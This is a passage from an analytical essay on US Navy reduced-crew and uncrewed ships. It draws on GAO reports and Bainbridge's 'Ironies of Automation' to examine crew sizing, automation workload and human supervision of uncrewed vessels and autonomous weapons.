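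In 2019 the Navy projected that growing to 355 ships would require about 26,000 more people on active duty by 2033. GAO thought such projections were too low because the Navy had based them on the positions it funded rather than those its ships required. If the Navy buys the ships before it can fill its existing vacancies, it will have fewer experienced sailors on each ship.

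## Does the lesson carry over to other automated systems?

The Navy designed the Fitzgerald and the McCain for large crews and cut those crews later. It designed the littoral combat ship and the Zumwalt-class destroyer for small crews from the start, which makes them a fairer test of whether machinery can replace sailors. Both classes ended up with larger crews than the Navy had planned, though still far smaller than those of older warships.

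| Ship | Early plan | Later crew |
|---|---|---|
| Littoral combat ship, core crew only | 40 | 50 (2013) |
| Littoral combat ship, core and mission crews | 55 to 60 | 70 (2016) |
| Zumwalt destroyer | 95, relaxed in 2001 to between 125 and 175 | 178, plus 28 for its aircraft (2020) |

*Littoral Combat Ship* (GAO, 2014) describes the Navy's original plan for 55 to 60 people per ship, divided into a core crew to run the ship and a mission crew to operate interchangeable equipment for fighting small boats, clearing mines or hunting submarines. The Navy later merged the two groups into one crew of 70, according to *LCS Crewing Operating Basing Schemes Are Changing* (Defense News, 2016). That is an increase of about a fifth. The Navy also assigned two crews to each ship. Previously, three crews had shared two ships.

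The Zumwalt's programme manager told Defense Daily, in *Navy Manning Up the DDG-1000 Zumwalt*, that the Navy needed more people for the ship's propulsion plant and computer networks. The planned crew was then 147, excluding the team that flies and maintains the helicopter. It had reached 178 by 2020, according to a briefing by NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *Destroyers (DDG 1000)*, updated in 2023, lists a crew of 197, which may or may not include the helicopter team.

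In GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), Pendleton said that crews tend to grow as the Navy gains experience with a new ship.

### Where the work went

In March 2013 the Navy sent the first littoral combat ship, USS Freedom, to Singapore for ten months to test the idea. Internal reports had warned that a core crew of 40 would be overworked, so the Navy added ten sailors. The crew still averaged about six hours of sleep a day against a standard of eight. The Center for Naval Analyses found no improvement over measurements from 2010 and 2011, when the core crew was 40.

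Extra sailors may still be useful. Equipment kept failing during the deployment, and sailors told GAO that they slept much less when it did. The ten newcomers joined too late for the ship's specialized courses, so experienced sailors had to train them at sea. Six hours of sleep was also no worse than the 5.7 hours that sailors averaged in the Navy's 2014 workweek study.

The core crew coped only with help that the Navy had not planned for. Sailors from the mission crew stood watches and maintained the engines. They could do this because the mission crew for fighting small boats includes engineers for its own boats, while the crew for hunting submarines has no engineers. At least two contractors, and sometimes six, were also aboard throughout the voyage from San Diego. Sailors in the engineering department said the ship would not have got under way without the contractors.

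The Navy Manpower Analysis Center then began to calculate how many people the ship needed. It started from the original concept, in which the core and mission crews worked separately, and did not account for the contractors or the full extent of the mission crew's help. The requirement might therefore reflect the planned division of work instead of the actual one.

More of the work moved ashore, where the number of staff supporting the ships rose from 271 in the Navy's 2011 estimate to 862. GAO calculated that each ship's annual life-cycle cost was approaching or might exceed that of a frigate with a much larger crew. The Pentagon objected that the Navy's figures for different types of ship were not comparable. But the Navy's estimate of the ships' operating costs, made before these increases, had a 90 percent chance of being too low.

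In 2021 GAO found that flying contractors around the world for maintenance had also left sailors unable to fix even basic faults, according to Navy Times' *Navy changing LCS maintenance and manning practices* (2023). The Navy then decided to have sailors do nearly all the maintenance, but in early 2022 it had still not determined which tasks they would take over, according to USNI News' *GAO Report on Littoral Combat Ship Program* (2022).

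The clearest link between a small crew and an accident comes from USS Fort Worth, another ship of the class, which badly damaged its engines in 2016. According to *The Unplanned Costs of an Unmanned Fleet* (Panter and Falcone, 2021), investigators blamed poor supervision of the watchstanders and found that the ship's leaders were busy with a different engineering failure at the time. The commander of the Pacific Fleet endorsed the findings and specifically pointed to the small crew. No investigator linked either of the 2017 collisions so directly to crew size, although the main cause on Fort Worth was also operator error.

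### Where small crews worked

The designs did reduce crew sizes. Even if its crew of 197 does not include the helicopter team, the Zumwalt sails with 168 fewer people than the 365 that GAO counted for an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer in 2003. At the savings rate GAO estimated then, that reduction would save about $470 million per ship over 35 years. But GAO had expected the Navy to save $18 billion on a class of 32 ships, and the Navy bought only three.

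The Freedom's deployment also had some successes. One crew replaced another overseas, and teams in Singapore maintained the ship from shore. The head of the surface forces said in Maritime Professional's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* that some of the automation had not worked as designed, but that the Navy had fixed part of it on later ships.

Other fleets had already operated with smaller crews. The British Type 23 and Dutch M-class frigates had crews 30 to 40 percent smaller than the previous generation's. GAO's 2003 report describes a reduction that involved little new technology. Certain ammunition and stores ships had crews of 435 and 508 when Navy sailors ran them, while the Military Sealift Command, which employs civilian mariners, ran the same types of ship with 182 to 215 people. GAO explained that the command hires more experienced seamen, staffs fewer watches, and maintains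 its ships and trains its people differently.

These were supply ships, and a warship needs extra people to fight and to control damage. Still, the comparison suggests that experience can make up for a smaller crew. After 2001, the Navy cut both crews and officer training, leaving its destroyers with fewer people and less experience.

### Why watching a machine can be hard work

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks. Usually the operator must watch the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge identified several problems with this:

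- **Attention fades.** Experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.
- **Skills fade.** An operator who only monitors gets no practice at the controls. When the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual and calls for more skill than normal.
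- **Taking over requires context.** Operators who run a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Some came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it.
- **Some decisions are impossible to check.** If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

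Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A budget office would expect to spend less on training for such systems.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that monitoring an automated system is not a job for unskilled people, because they would not know what to look for and could not take over.

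The Navy had the alarm problem on USS Makin Island, an amphibious assault ship. It bought a commercial control system to reduce the crew, and the system ran 92 percent of the equipment on this ship and the next of its kind. When Navy inspectors tested it in March 2009, they found so many false alarms that sailors would learn to ignore them, and concluded that the ship would need more people to monitor its equipment, according to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding*. The Navy accepted the ship anyway. The ship lost electrical power several times on its first deployment, and Navy engineers said the manufacturer's instructions were not good enough for sailors to operate or repair the system. The Navy has since spent more than $90 million on repairs and replacement parts for three ships.

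The experiments Bainbridge cites support only part of the argument. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. This shows that an aid can add to the workload, but not how often it does. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies, found the same problems in newer technology, but it relied on published or reported cases, which made it hard to tell how widespread the problems were. The half-hour limit applies to dull displays, whereas the McCain's bridge team had too many ships and reports to follow at once.

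The sailor in the McCain's after steering station took control without checking the rudder order on his console, which fits Bainbridge's account of a sudden takeover. But the Navy had never properly taught the crew to transfer steering with the new controls, so their problem was not skill lost through lack of practice.

Bainbridge's remedies take time and people. Operators can run the system by hand for part of each shift or practise on a realistic simulator. Designers can make failures obvious, and can have a process shut itself down when that is cheap and safe. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the plant should not be built.

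### Ships with nobody aboard

Panter, a former naval officer, and Falcone, then chief engineer of a littoral combat ship, apply that ship's record to vessels with no crew. They argue that the Navy expects uncrewed ships to save money in the same way, and that the savings could disappear for the same reasons. They do not discuss the 2017 collisions.

They think some of the problems will be worse on ships without crews. On the littoral combat ships, sailors gradually learned to fix equipment by using it and by watching contractors. Nobody can learn this way on an empty ship, and contractors cannot fly out to one that has no living quarters. Sailors are also the last backup when machinery fails, because they can use a fire extinguisher or patch a leaking pipe. Without them, a small fault or minor battle damage could disable the ship.

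Panter and Falcone acknowledge that design flaws and installation mistakes caused most of the littoral combat ship's engineering failures. This weakens the comparison, because better engineering might prevent many of those failures on an uncrewed ship. They also accept that leaving people off makes sense for a vessel with a narrow role and equipment too complex for a sailor to repair. They advise testing thoroughly before buying in quantity, and using uncrewed ships where it matters little whether they survive the first attacks.

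In September 2026 Matthew Shortal, a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, told the National Commission on the Future of the Navy that the Navy should move faster on uncrewed systems. He said he had seen reports of a 96 percent crewed, 4 percent uncrewed split. He argued that a couple of billion dollars more for uncrewed systems was not enough and that the Navy needed to "start killing manned programs" (Seck, 2026, *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says*). The commission is due to deliver its first findings in early 2027.

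A spending target does not determine how many people should supervise the ships. The Navy has said that people will control any uncrewed ship that carries missiles or guns. According to The National Interest's *The Navy’s New Unmanned Fleet Need a Captain on Deck*, crews on nearby ships will probably do this in the coming decades, which could add to their workload. Unless the Navy includes this work in those ships' crew requirements, sailors whose weeks are already full will have to do it.

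The Navy's analysts have little work to measure on a new kind of ship, so the first estimate of its crew size will depend heavily on assumptions, as the figure of 40 for the littoral combat ship did. The most important assumption will be how many vessels one person can supervise.

Suppose that the Navy has 12 uncrewed vessels and that each needs a supervisor's full attention 5 percent of the time, or 72 minutes a day. Three sailors share each supervising post around the clock. If problems on different vessels are unrelated, the chance that two or more of a supervisor's *n* vessels need attention at the same moment is:

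1 − 0.95ⁿ − *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

| Vessels per supervisor | Sailors needed for 12 vessels | Hours a week when two or more of a supervisor's vessels need attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 19.9 |

With 12 vessels, the supervisor has on average 0.6 of a person's work, but would face two or more problems at once for about 20 hours a week. Planners who looked only at the average would conclude that one person was enough. Real problems would also cluster, because a storm, a crowded strait or an enemy attack affects several vessels together. The Navy would have to set the number of vessels per supervisor by testing supervisors with several failures at once.

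### From steering errors to weapons

The strongest parallel with the destroyers is how the Navy decides how many people it needs. In 2002 it set crew requirements to fit its budget. The case for uncrewed ships also depends partly on saving money on personnel, so planners will again have a reason to choose a low staffing figure before they have measured the work.

The harm from too few people or too little training can also stay hidden for a long time. The McCain's crew sailed for months before the gap in their training became dangerous. Until an uncrewed ship needs rescuing, a supervisor who couldn't rescue it may look as capable as one who could. Years without an accident would reassure the Navy in either case, much as safe voyages made expired certifications seem normal before 2017.

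But people were steering both destroyers. The Fitzgerald's officers saw the other ship for themselves, and the McCain's captain had chosen a mode with less automation. No computer on either ship made a decision that a person failed to check. The collisions are therefore good evidence about training, fatigue and confusing controls, but not about how well people supervise a machine that acts by itself. The false alarms on the Makin Island are more relevant to that question.

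The gap is wider for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Neither crew was deciding whether to use force when the accidents happened. An officer avoiding a collision needs to know where another ship is going, and that ship's crew normally wants to avoid a collision too. Someone supervising a weapon must judge what the target is and whether attacking it is lawful, and an enemy may be trying to deceive both the supervisor and the machine. If the weapon selects a target within seconds, the supervisor has the task that Bainbridge called impossible. Stopping the weapon can also be dangerous, because a ship that holds its fire may be hit by an incoming missile.

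A closer case for weapons is USS Gettysburg's downing of an American jet, because that crew did have to decide whether to fire.

In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson (2025) questions replacing people with machines in war on different grounds. He argues from history that when evenly matched countries fight for survival, each side keeps escalating until only large numbers of people can settle the outcome. If he is right, a navy that cuts its crews because it has autonomous weapons could run short of trained people in a long war, even if the weapons work as designed.
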